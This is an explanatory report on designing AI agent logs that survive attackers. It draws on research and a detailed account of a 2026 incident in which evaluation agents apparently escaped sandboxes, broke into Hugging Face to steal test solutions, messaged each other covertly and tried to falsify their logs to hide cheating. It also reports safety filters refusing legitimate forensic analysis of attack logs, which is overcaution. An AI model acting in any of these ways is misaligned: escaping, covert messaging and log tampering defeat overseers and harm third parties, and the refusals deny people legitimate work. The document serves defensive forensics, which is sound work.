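# Designing AI Logs to Survive an Attacker from the Start

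## What AI logs record and what an attacker on the machine can do to them

A log is a file or database in which software writes an entry for each event, usually with the time and the account responsible. Administrators use logs to find faults and investigate break-ins. Systems that run on large language models need extra kinds of entry because text steers most of what they do. This text includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and any documents, emails or web pages the model reads. Agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a shell, a browser or a database, need these entries most. Each agent session produces a trace, the ordered record of its inputs, model outputs, tool calls and results.

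Agent software commonly writes its trace to the endpoint (the laptop, server or container it runs on). An attacker who takes over the endpoint can try to delete the trace, alter it, or add events that never happened. Computer security has had partial solutions to this problem since the 1990s. Agents complicate the problem because an outsider can sometimes get the agent itself to damage the log.

### The records behind a leaked file

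*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a teaching case, with invented records, of an inquiry into an email sent by an AI agent. A firm lets the agent read one folder of documents, summarise it and send emails. On 6 March 2026 the agent emails a file to an outside press address, after a confirmation in its chat window. The agent's log entry holds the user account, the recipient, a digest that identifies the attachment, and the confirmation. The firm's mail gateway logs the delivery. Its authorisation server, which issues permissions, has no record of one that covers the email. Together, the three logs show that the file left the firm and, if the server's log is complete, that nobody had authorised the transfer, but they do not show why the agent sent it.

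To explain why an agent sent an email, an investigator needs the user's prompt and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), which show whether anybody asked for it. The request may also have come from a prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a file, email or web page and the model follows them as if the user had typed them. Without the exact text that the agent retrieved, the investigator cannot tell a planted instruction from an ordinary mistake. Tool calls, with their arguments and results, show what the agent tried and what came back. The versions of the model, system prompt, tool definitions and filters in force that day show whether a recent update could have introduced the fault. Identity and permission records show for whom the agent acted and what it was allowed to do.

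Log entries that omit key details can be nearly as bad as missing ones. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that records a database call but not the query or the returned data. In another example, the log shows that an agent sent an email, but not that a policy check had blocked an earlier version or that a person approved the second attempt. The paper also proves that if every relevant entry lacks a field that a rule depends on (such as "this tool requires prior approval"), nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many other events it contains. When one agent hands a task to another and the log keeps only the second agent's call, the record of who was responsible is similarly lost.

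*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and deployers store, by default, all inputs and outputs of the model and the components around it, such as filters and the code that assembles prompts. Each record should include a timestamp, anonymised user and session identifiers, location data and the component's identity. The logs should also include the model's written reasoning, although it does not always match the process that produced the action. For every model version, developers should keep system documentation and a change log covering training data, feedback, learning methods and changes to the surrounding code. For tools, the paper recommends recording what the agent did or attempted, what the tool returned, what usage instructions the agent had, how it gained access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use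 (the contents of a shopping cart, for instance).

Ezell and colleagues' worked case is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft then fixed. The public advisories explain that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. To find out why the model complied and whether the fix is adequate, Ezell and colleagues would also want the email as Copilot ingested it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the reasoning traces and the change log of the defences.

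They recommend keeping everything for an initial period, extending that period when an investigation needs it, and setting longer periods from the outset for agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions. They do not ask for indefinite storage because complete logs cost money and hold personal data. Some customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default, which may make a full investigation impossible. Rerunning the agent is a poor substitute for a lost trace. Gruber and Hilgert (2026) point out in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis of OpenClaw* that the model, the environment and the changing context jointly determine each step, so the same request can leave a different trace each time.

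### The life of a log entry

Four levels of attacker are relevant to AI logs. A user-level attacker has an ordinary account on the endpoint, and an administrator-level attacker has full control of it. A storage-level attacker has credentials for the log store and may never touch the endpoint. The fourth is the operator, the organisation that runs the log. It becomes an attacker when an entry would embarrass it or when one of its staff wants the entry removed.

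The entry for the leaked file starts in the harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools. According to *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), compliance guidance recommends writing the entry when the event happens, because a record reconstructed at the end of the workflow is weaker. The delay from logging immediately can be small. Nian and colleagues measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds for a design that checks each action before it runs and writes a tamper-evident record, which can still be altered later, but not without detection.

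The entry then waits in a local buffer, which is a file or memory on the endpoint. Gruber and Hilgert examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that runs on the user's machine. They found the full history of conversations and tool calls in files under a hidden directory in the user's home directory. The same hidden directory holds credentials for the model provider and the messaging accounts, so an intruder with access to the user's account can reach both the history and the credentials.

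An attacker can sometimes tamper with an agent's logs without having an account on the machine. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, ran sixteen attacks against OpenClaw and three similar assistants. In one attack, a person who could only send the agent messages tried to gain write access to its log files, and succeeded on three of the four assistants. Because the agent acts with the user's permissions, a stranger who can steer it becomes a user-level attacker. One of the three, NemoClaw, runs the agent inside a container that blocked changes to its configuration but left the logs open to tampering. The team counted an attack as successful if any of three attempts worked, so the result shows that tampering is possible but not how often it succeeds. They judged success by monitoring file writes from the operating system's kernel rather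 than relying on the agent's reports.

A forwarding program then sends the entry across the network to a log store. The exposure window is the time between an event and the moment its record is out of the attacker's reach. If the forwarder sends a batch once a minute, an intruder has up to a minute to remove the evidence of the break-in. The store keeps the entry until the retention period ends, and write-once storage blocks changes and deletion before a set date.

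A log may not be checked until months after it was written, and careful reading is a weak way to detect changes. For *Hearsay* (2026), Dai, Yang and colleagues changed one passage in each of 115 agent records and gave the altered and clean copies to separate readers. One language model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the clean ones. Human readers, by majority of three, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the clean ones. A useful check needs something to compare the log with, such as a digest held by someone else or a second record of the same events.

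Without special protection, the four attackers have roughly these options:

| Stage | User | Administrator | Storage | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | Change the agent's settings, or run tools outside the agent | Replace the agent software so that it writes false entries or none | No reach | Choose which events and fields to leave out |
| Local buffer | Edit or delete files that the account owns | Edit any file; copy signing keys and upload credentials | No reach | Decide how long entries wait and when local copies expire |
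| Transport | Stop a forwarder that runs under the same account | Block or delay entries, or send invented ones under the machine's identity | Write invented entries straight to the store | Drop entries on arrival |
| Storage | No reach | Whatever the machine's upload credentials permit | Read, alter or delete entries | Read, alter or delete entries, and change the retention rules |
| Checking | Hand over a doctored file, if the checker collects it from the endpoint | Make a checking tool on the endpoint report success | Supply an old or edited copy | Withhold records, or rebuild and re-sign the whole log |

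Moving entries off the endpoint therefore changes which attacker matters most. Once an entry has left a laptop, an intruder with full control of that laptop can do little to change or delete it, provided the laptop's upload credentials only allow adding entries. The people who hold the store's credentials now have that power. NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, has one control for protecting audit information from unauthorised change and deletion, and another for dividing duties so that no one person holds all of them.

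### Five properties of a usable log

A log needs five properties to withstand these attackers. Each can fail while the other four hold, as variations on the firm's email records show.

- Completeness means that the log has an entry for every relevant event. In one version of the case that Zhao and colleagues describe, the agent's signed log passes verification and lists three external emails, while the mail gateway recorded four.
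- Integrity means that nobody has altered the entries. A log can list all four emails and still be false, because someone has replaced the press address in one entry with that of the firm's own client.
- Survival means that the record still exists. The authorisation server recorded every permission correctly, and then a storage migration destroyed the entries for the hour in question.
- Attribution means that the record identifies who acted. Every entry is present and genuine, but the account name in it belongs to the agent and several employees alike.
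- Confidentiality means that only the right people can read the log. The entries are faultless, and any employee can open them and read the client's documents.

A more complete log puts more confidential information at risk. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log may hold the full task, the model's intermediate reasoning, personal data and details of access tokens, which makes it a valuable target. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on how to collect evidence rather than as part of their definition of auditability. That is reasonable for an auditor, but an intruder already inside a firm's network can steal more data if the log is readable.

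A log can keep its integrity and still be incomplete. Zhao and colleagues compare two possible histories. In the first, an agent sends two emails, both with valid permission. In the second, it also sends a third without permission and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both histories and its signatures verify, so the log alone cannot reliably show that every email had permission. A hash chain links each entry to the one before it, so that a change breaks the later links, but it cannot reveal an email that was never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a tamper-evident logging system for agents, lists completeness as an explicit non-goal.

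Logs can have gaps even without an attacker. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and saves neither it nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, Dai and colleagues found that 19 had records with missing tool calls. The records looked orderly, and the researchers found the gaps only because they had kept a second record outside the harness.

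### The limit on every design

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) states at the start that once an attacker controls a machine, the machine writes whatever the attacker wants. No design can prevent this, but a design can protect the entries written before the takeover. An investigator depends on observers that the attacker does not control for evidence of what happened afterwards.

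Schneier and Kelsey also note that cryptography can reveal that someone has deleted log entries, but only if the machine eventually contacts a trusted one, and that it cannot stop the deletion. They say prevention requires physical means, such as write-once disks or a paper printout. They concede that a permanent, reliable and fast connection to a trusted machine would make their method unnecessary, since each entry could be sent as soon as it was written. Designers must then choose how often to send entries based on how often they expect a compromise.

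Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the records of aider, a coding assistant, and then made the program falsify those records as it ran. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and inserted a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain verified in all 28 because the program had sealed the false records. The researchers had also placed a ledger outside the harness, which logged the traffic to and from the model, every process that started and every file that changed. Comparing the ledger with aider's records exposed all 28 falsifications. This was the easiest of their tests, since they knew what was false. In 84 later runs, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, the method found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented text raised no false alarms.

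The result depends entirely on the second observer being independent, and it has limits. The ledger recorded the exit code of the last command in a session but not its output, and the tasks lasted seven minutes at most. More important for a real break-in, the adversary in these tests was the harness, which could not write to the ledger. An intruder with administrator control of the endpoint could attack a ledger on the same machine, so the second record would have to come from elsewhere. It could come from the mail gateway or authorisation server, as in the case by Zhao and colleagues, or from the model provider, whose stored copies of 708 calls matched the researchers' ledger exactly.

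Dai and colleagues used language models to review sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had an append-only log, but the agent software writes it itself. The other thirteen had no such log. A second model agreed with fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and gave partial credit on the other, but the sample that human annotators rechecked did not include this question.

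### The case for designing early

Andrea Fortuna, who writes on digital forensics and incident response, observes in *When the AI lies to its own logs* (May 2026) that most organisations adopt agents to save work, so they monitor uptime and cost and neglect evidence. If an agent can write to its own log, an attacker can plant an instruction to suppress or falsify entries. Once malware has copied the credentials and session files, Fortuna argues, it is almost impossible to establish who did what unless the logging was "designed for adversarial conditions from day one".

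Fortuna recommends keeping largely the same records as Ezell and colleagues, but gives more detail on retrieval: which passages a search returned, from which sources, at what similarity threshold, and whether the ranking shifted over time. Fortuna also counts performance data as evidence, since a sudden jump in response time or in the amount of text the model processes may be a sign of interference. Organisations should define these records before they expand their use of agents, and make sure that no agent can overwrite them. Fortuna reports that in many deployments the relevant data expires within seven to thirty days, while lawyers are still working out the scope of the incident.

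This is a practitioner's argument with no measurements of its own, and some of its figures come from security vendors with products to sell. Tests by Pirch and colleagues support the part about tampering. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reports that the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has called for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems themselves.

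The claim about timing is harder to assess. Part of it must be true, because nothing an organisation installs after an incident can recover an entry that nobody wrote or prove that an unprotected old entry is genuine. But an organisation that starts late may still have a gateway's records or a provider's copies, and it can protect all later entries. Fortuna does not estimate how far these measures would make up for a late start, or what the early design would have cost.

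## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: which records survived

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks, each built on a real vulnerability. It ran the AI agents in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet. Some got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the test's solutions. Hugging Face had traces of the intrusion but could not identify the intruder. OpenAI, which had records of its agents, did not know they had attacked Hugging Face. The two companies connected their investigations on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.

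### A log from a stranger's machine

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security signals from the company's servers. According to its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, a correlation between several signals exposed the break-in. Hatagale adds in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that the system connected the signals correctly but did not raise the alert's priority or page the on-call staff, which delayed the response.

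By 16 July, Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events and a list of credentials the intruder had taken. It could tell that the attacker was an automated agent system working through many short-lived sandboxes. It did not know which language model powered the agents, or whether that model was a commercial service or one anybody can download.

Hugging Face followed with a detailed reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. It covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face later corrected its wording on the duration, as Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems.

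The record of these actions came from a code sandbox that belonged to neither company. A customer of Modal, a cloud provider, had put it on the public internet, and the agents took it over and ran the campaign from there. According to the summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face staff retrieved "some of the agent logs" from the sandbox while they were stopping the intrusion. They mapped the log entries to shell commands and to submissions in the evaluation, then correlated the actions with Hugging Face's own platform logs, in particular those from the dataset-processing servers, the API (the interface other programs use to access the site) and the container the agents had entered.

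The match matters because the agents fully controlled the sandbox where their log was stored. When Hugging Face's server also recorded a command arriving at the same moment, an investigator has two records from different machines. Actions from the first two days cannot have a match in Hugging Face's logs because the agents had not yet reached its systems. The summary does not include the share of the 17,600 actions that had a match.

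We can only infer what Hugging Face would have lost without the sandbox logs. It would still have had its platform logs, and the agents' results passed through its own API and datasets, so it could probably have identified the affected servers. It would probably have lost the record of the first two days, of the failed attempts that never reached its systems, and of much of the order in which the agents worked. Hatagale reports that the agents had left the decryption key scattered through their own logs, so without those logs Hugging Face might also have been unable to read some of the stolen data.

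Another record came from public Hugging Face repositories, where the agents had stored tools and stolen files. HiddenLayer, a security company, was monitoring such repositories. Its software listed 544 objects in two of them and retrieved 510, as the company explains in SC Media's *Dead drops in public*. The upload times span only 8 hours and 36 minutes, about 8% of the campaign, but they fall in the period when the agents were gaining wider access. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI supplied the material, so an investigator could use it to check part of either company's account. The scanning service VirusTotal also held copies, because Hugging Face sends files there to be checked for malware, not to preserve them for an investigation.

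### What OpenAI had recorded

OpenAI had much better evidence of what the agents were doing. It held their written reasoning, actions and outputs, along with records from Artifactory, the server that supplied the sandboxes' software packages. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that staff saw parts of the problem early. On about 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory to exchange messages with other agents, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary.

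Late on 4 July, Artifactory failed under the agents' activity. The next day responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of the server. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running within hours. Preserving the old storage first was probably one of the most useful decisions of the response, because rebuilding a server normally destroys the evidence on it. According to OpenAI's report, agents wrote their first file to the old server on 20 April and their first message on 12 May.

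It is less clear whether the messages survived. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, lists deleting the messages among the steps OpenAI took after the outage. OpenAI's report mentions the preserved storage but not the deletion. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI cleared the messages from the working server and kept the old copy.

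The monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July after finding unusual requests from accounts associated with Artifactory. Nothing yet linked the requests to Hugging Face. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an account at an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account.

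A matching credential is weaker evidence than the server name, because two unrelated attackers can hold the same leaked credential. The agents had found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. The server name points to one company, because OpenAI ran that server for its own research. Together with the storage account, the name made a coincidence unlikely.

On 17 July, three days before the match, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Both companies already had the evidence that later connected the two cases, but Hugging Face's public disclosure did not name the storage account or the hostname. If OpenAI had received either one that day, it could have searched its own records for it. OpenAI found out what its agents had done to another company 23 days after the alert of 27 June.

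### One credential, many agents

OpenAI had given many of its agents the same credential for Artifactory. If the server recorded a message at 16:01 with that credential, any holder of the credential could have sent it, even if the entry was genuine, complete and safely stored. A hash chain would not help identify the sender, because it protects only what the entry contains, and the entry never included the individual agent's identity.

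An investigator can recover the identity only from another record that separates the agents. That record might be each container's network address, if the server logged it and no two containers shared one, or the agents' own transcripts, searched for the command that produced the message. Doing this for an incident this large takes work. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 agents took part in the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

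OpenAI could attribute many of the actions to one of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol or an internal research model that did most of the work. Hugging Face could not make this distinction, and its summary of 27 July refers throughout to "the agent". Hugging Face also marked its explanation of the motive as an inference, because the agents' reasoning was in OpenAI's records. The firm in the teaching case of the leaked file was in the same position.

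The incident produced several other entries with a genuine but unhelpful name:

- The agents used leaked credentials that belonged to real Hugging Face users, so a log would list those users as the people responsible.
- Hugging Face had issued one credential for its internal access system to several groups of servers, according to Hatagale. An entry showing that credential could not identify which group it had come from.
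- The agents created administrator accounts on OpenAI's server, and responders later removed 22 of them. Any action under those accounts carried a name that an agent had made up.

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads after the July outage. Willison recounts that the agents then began to exchange messages through a part of the server that required no login. This left investigators with even less information. OpenAI's report lists poor attribution among the risks that its original network controls were supposed to address. A separate, short-lived credential for each agent run would have made most entries on the old server much easier to trace, but only if the server had also refused requests without one.

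### Analysing the logs with a language model

Hugging Face used language models to analyze its 17,000 events, starting with leading commercial models hosted by their developers. The analysis required sending these models large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hatagale says Claude Opus and Fable refused a large part of the work.

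Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Running it in-house meant that no outside provider received a copy of the attack logs, which contained working passwords and access tokens. Hugging Face used the model to build the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

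Processing every event was worthwhile because most of the actions failed and, by Hatagale's count, only 56 (about 0.3% of the total) moved stolen data out. A random 1% sample of the log would more likely than not have missed all 56. The agents had also compressed and encrypted much of the material, so a text search would have found little. Once GLM-5.2 had worked out the method and the key, it recovered roughly four times as many findings as the first pass, most of them access tokens. Hugging Face needed that list to know which tokens to replace.

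It is hard to judge how far to trust the rest of the model's analysis, because the disclosure gives no error rate. Language models were unreliable at spotting forged passages in tests by Dai and colleagues, although that is a different task from building a timeline. Some findings are easy to check, such as a decrypted token, which has a recognisable format and can be confirmed as genuine by the service that issued it. There is no similar test for a judgement that a series of actions was a decoy. The attacker also wrote the text in the log, so it could contain instructions aimed at the model that reads it.

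Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing a capable model before an incident, and having it ready to run on the organisation's own machines. A smaller firm may not have the hardware. It could arrange access with a provider in advance, but it would then have to send its logs to that provider.

### "No evidence of" and "evidence of no"

Both companies reported some of their findings as a lack of evidence that something had happened. The strength of such a finding depends on how likely the records were to show the event if it had occurred. Suppose, for illustration, that an investigator starts with a 20% suspicion that an intruder altered a dataset. If the logs would reveal such a change nine times out of ten, finding nothing reduces the suspicion to about 2%. If they would reveal it only three times out of ten, the suspicion falls only to about 15%. The investigator could truthfully report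 "we found no evidence of tampering" in either case.

In its 16 July disclosure, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site), and that it had "verified" its container images and published packages as clean. The first statement means only that the investigation had not found tampering by then. The second implies that somebody checked the images and packages themselves, perhaps against known good copies, although Hugging Face did not explain how.

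In a similar case from OpenAI's report, the agents replaced a trusted software image on Artifactory with one of their own. OpenAI confirmed the replacement and found no evidence that any other workload had downloaded or run the new image. That is reassuring if the server logged every download and the agents, who had repeatedly gained administrator rights on it, did not alter or delete those entries. The report addresses neither condition. Elsewhere it states flatly that the incident had no impact on customer data, without identifying the records that support the claim.

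Hugging Face concluded on 27 July that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets. The recovered sandbox logs can show that the agents opened those five, but they cannot rule out a sixth because Hugging Face retrieved only some of the logs. The conclusion that the agents accessed no other customer content has to rest on the company's own access logs, so its reliability depends on how much those logs cover.

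### Completeness, integrity, survival and confidentiality

On 16 July Hugging Face wrote of analysing the "full attacker action log", but eleven days later it referred only to the actions it had been able to recover. The two companies' timelines also appear to disagree. Dubach, following Hugging Face, puts the first recovered command with administrator rights on an outside sandbox at 04:01 on 9 July. The first such access that OpenAI confirms on the Modal sandbox was at 11:34 that day, seven and a half hours later. The companies may have meant different machines or used different standards of proof. If they meant the same event, OpenAI's timeline is missing the start of it. OpenAI does not discuss the difference in its report or compare its transcripts with Hugging Face's list of actions.

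The records may also be unreliable, because some of the agents tried to falsify them. OpenAI found that models had tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the automated grader. It reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately saw, and that it found little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers. Yet noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Both findings can be true only if they concern different copies of the records or different kinds of tampering.

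On 19 July the agents also read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used them. Such credentials might let an attacker send false readings to the tool, depending on what they permit.

METR's investigators could not settle every doubt about the records' integrity either. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises and depended on material held by OpenAI to examine the agents' reasoning. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where noted. There is no sign that OpenAI altered anything, but no outsider has a second copy of the records for most of the agents' activity.

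The records on the sandbox survived partly through luck. The agents had full control of the machine, its owner could have reset it at any time, and Willison lists cleaning up among the agents' final steps, but Hugging Face reached the records before they were lost. At OpenAI, responders preserved the Artifactory storage on 5 July and the files from the Organization 1 account two weeks later. They also wiped and reinstalled the compromised servers and began to rebuild the surrounding system. Wiping servers is a normal way to remove an intruder, but it erases the disks, and the report does not mention whether anyone copied them first.

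Confidentiality failed badly. The public repositories held working credentials during the attack, including a database credential with no expiry date. HiddenLayer also found files that the agents had copied from Hugging Face's infrastructure and left where anyone could read them. These files were left over from an earlier security test by another AI agent, and included that agent's strategy notes, error log and raw session transcript.

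### What OpenAI has promised to change

OpenAI's plan is mainly to detect trouble sooner. The company is setting a common baseline for monitoring its research systems, which covers identities and permissions, network traffic, and administrative changes. It is adding sensors to individual machines and setting up decoys that raise an alarm when something accesses them. It is also extending the automated review of models' written reasoning to training and evaluation, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has access to tools.

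The plan also sets time limits. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitors detect worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page somebody at any hour. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule may matter more than the new sensors, because the monitoring tool did raise an alert on 27 June, and responders correctly traced it to ExploitGym but let the run continue.

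OpenAI believes its current review of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made that judgement after the breach, when it knew what to look for, and the report does not describe an independent test.

The plan has much less on preserving evidence. It sets no retention period for agent transcripts or server logs, and it does not mention tamper-evident records or a separate log store that a compromised research machine could not alter. It also does not include a separate credential for each agent, although OpenAI had already withdrawn the shared one. OpenAI may have made such changes without publishing them. The report gives no cost for the work, so other organisations cannot use it to estimate the cost of a similar retrofit.

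## Coding agents: logs on the laptop, at the gateway and with the provider

During the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the record that the other needed. A firm whose programmers use coding agents can partly avoid this problem by setting up several records of each session in advance.

A coding agent reads and edits files on a programmer's computer and runs commands there. Two well-known examples are Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and OpenAI's Codex. Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to repair a failing test. The agent reads some files, runs commands, looks up a ticket in the company's issue tracker and sends the repaired code to the company's code host. Three weeks later, somebody discovers that a file of passwords left the laptop for an outside address during the session. Up to five records could help to explain it:

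| Record | What it can show | What it misses | Who can alter stored entries | Default lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session file on the laptop | Prompts, replies, commands and their results | Sessions run with saving turned off | User or administrator of the laptop | 30 days |
| Telemetry, the event data that the agent software exports | Tool calls, permission decisions and the account responsible | The text of prompts, replies and commands, unless the firm turns it on | Storage or operator | None until the firm sets it up |
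| Gateway log | Requests to the model and its replies | Actions outside the agent; traffic that avoids the gateway | Storage or operator | The firm decides |
| Provider's copy | The same requests and replies | Actions outside the agent; most sessions under a zero-retention contract | The provider | From nothing to six years |
| Logs of the services contacted | Requests that arrived | The reason for a request, and anything that stayed on the laptop | Each service's administrators | Each service decides |

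### The session file

According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code saves each session as plain text in the user's home directory and keeps it for 30 days so that the user can resume the work. In the example, the file has nine days left when the firm learns of the leak. Programmers can lengthen the period. tsukuboshi's *I investigated the storage location and retention period (cleanupPeriodDays) of Claude Code* points out that they can also run scripted sessions without saving a file.

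The file is the most detailed of the five records, but a user-level attacker can edit or delete it, and often the agent can too. *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces* (Qin, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the coding agents tested could alter their own traces.

A firm can at least watch the files. In *Blacklight*, written for the security company SpecterOps, Kramer (2026) advises defenders to start with an inventory of agent files on every machine, listing their owners, permissions, sizes and modification times without opening them. On Linux and macOS, a monitoring tool can then check the files for changes every 60 seconds.

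Detecting that someone has read a file is harder, but a thief only needs to read a transcript to steal the passwords in it. Windows can log reads, but an administrator has to turn on file auditing and mark the files to be audited. Linux can also log reads, but doing so generates a very large number of events. On macOS, the standard monitoring reports only changes, and detecting reads requires specially signed software with access to the whole disk.

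Session files sometimes survive on machines where nobody tried to protect them. In *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* (2026), the security research group OpenAnalysis describes an attacker who broke into a server belonging to a friend of the researchers and used it to attack other organisations. The friend downloaded the attacker's working directory before cleaning the server. The directory held complete installations of Claude Code and Codex, with the attacker's prompts, the tools the agents had used and the models' written reasoning.

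Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the researchers recovered more than 1,000 sessions. The prompts were often vague, and Claude filled in the technical steps. This would have been hard to establish from the victims' logs, because they would show the commands that reached the victims' systems but not how little the attacker had asked for. The attacker had also copied entire agent installations, including their histories, between servers that other people controlled. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* adds that some sessions contained the attacker's job applications.

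These records survived because the attacker was careless and the server's owner copied the directory before deleting it. An investigator would still have to match each session against the victim's logs, as with the sandbox logs that Hugging Face recovered.

Other attackers have made the same mistake. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on a large collection of prompt logs that attackers left on machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers exposed this material online by accident. Neither collection shows how many attackers delete their logs, since those who succeed would not appear in it.

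### Telemetry from the agent software

Claude Code can send events to a server of the firm's choice through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, this export is off until somebody configures it, and then sends log events every five seconds by default. A program can delete a file much faster than that, and researchers have built systems that cut the delay to milliseconds, but sending events every five seconds is much better than leaving them in a file on the laptop for a month.

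The default events record the length of each prompt and reply but not the text. In the example, an investigator would learn that the agent ran a shell command at 15:12 and whether a stored rule or the programmer had approved it, but not what the command was.

The firm can turn on several levels of detail:

- One setting adds shell commands in full. It also adds other tool arguments, such as file paths and web addresses, but Claude Code shortens any value over 512 characters and limits the total to about 4,000.
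- Another adds the content that tools return, up to 60 KB for each item. It works only with tracing, a beta feature that links each prompt to the model requests and tool calls that followed.
- A third exports the complete messages between Claude Code and the model, apart from the model's extended thinking, which Claude Code always removes.

When Claude Code logs complete messages, each one repeats the conversation so far, so a long session will exceed the default limit of 60 KB and Claude Code will cut the text. The firm can avoid this by having Claude Code write whole messages to files and export only a pointer to each file. However, those files stay on the laptop until another program collects them, and if an attacker deletes them first, the firm will have only the pointers.

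For most firms, the setting that adds commands to the telemetry is probably the best place to start, because it records what the agent tried to do without adding much volume. Commands can contain passwords, so the firm then has to guard the telemetry as carefully as the laptop.

When the programmer signs in with a Claude account, each telemetry event carries an email address and identifiers for the account, the organisation and the session. If Claude Code uses an API key (a credential for programs) or reaches the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, Anthropic supplies only identifiers for the installation and the session, so the firm has to add the programmer's name itself.

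In all of these cases, the agent acts under the programmer's identity, so it has no account of its own. Tracing adds identifiers for each subagent (a helper that the main agent starts) and for the agent that started it. OpenAI's package server lacked this detail in July, when many agents shared one credential.

Two other features help an investigator interpret a gap in the logs. Claude Code numbers its events, so a missing number shows that an event never arrived. An investigator cannot tell from the numbers whether a stream ended too early, and an attacker who controls the software can number false events correctly. Claude Code also reports each routine clean-up of old session files, with the retention period and the number of files deleted. If a four-day-old session file has disappeared and the retention period was 30 days, the clean-up probably did not delete it.

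A firm can set the telemetry options for all its laptops through managed settings, which override a programmer's own. Locking the receiving server's address does not stop a programmer from turning off a stream, so administrators have to lock that choice separately. Before version 2.1.217, a programmer's settings could also redirect part of the telemetry to another server, so a firm that relies on the lock should check which versions its laptops run.

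### A gateway between the agent and the model

A gateway is a server that the firm runs between its agents and the model provider. As Anthropic describes it, programmers sign in to the gateway, which forwards their requests using a credential that the firm holds. Claude Code comes with such a gateway. According to Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway*, this gateway checks each sign-in against the firm's identity system and lets the firm decide where telemetry and audit logs go.

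Since the laptop holds no provider credential, an intruder there can use the company's account only through the gateway. Blocking the gateway would also cut the agent off from its model. The gateway's record is therefore harder to suppress than telemetry, which an intruder can stop while the agent keeps working.

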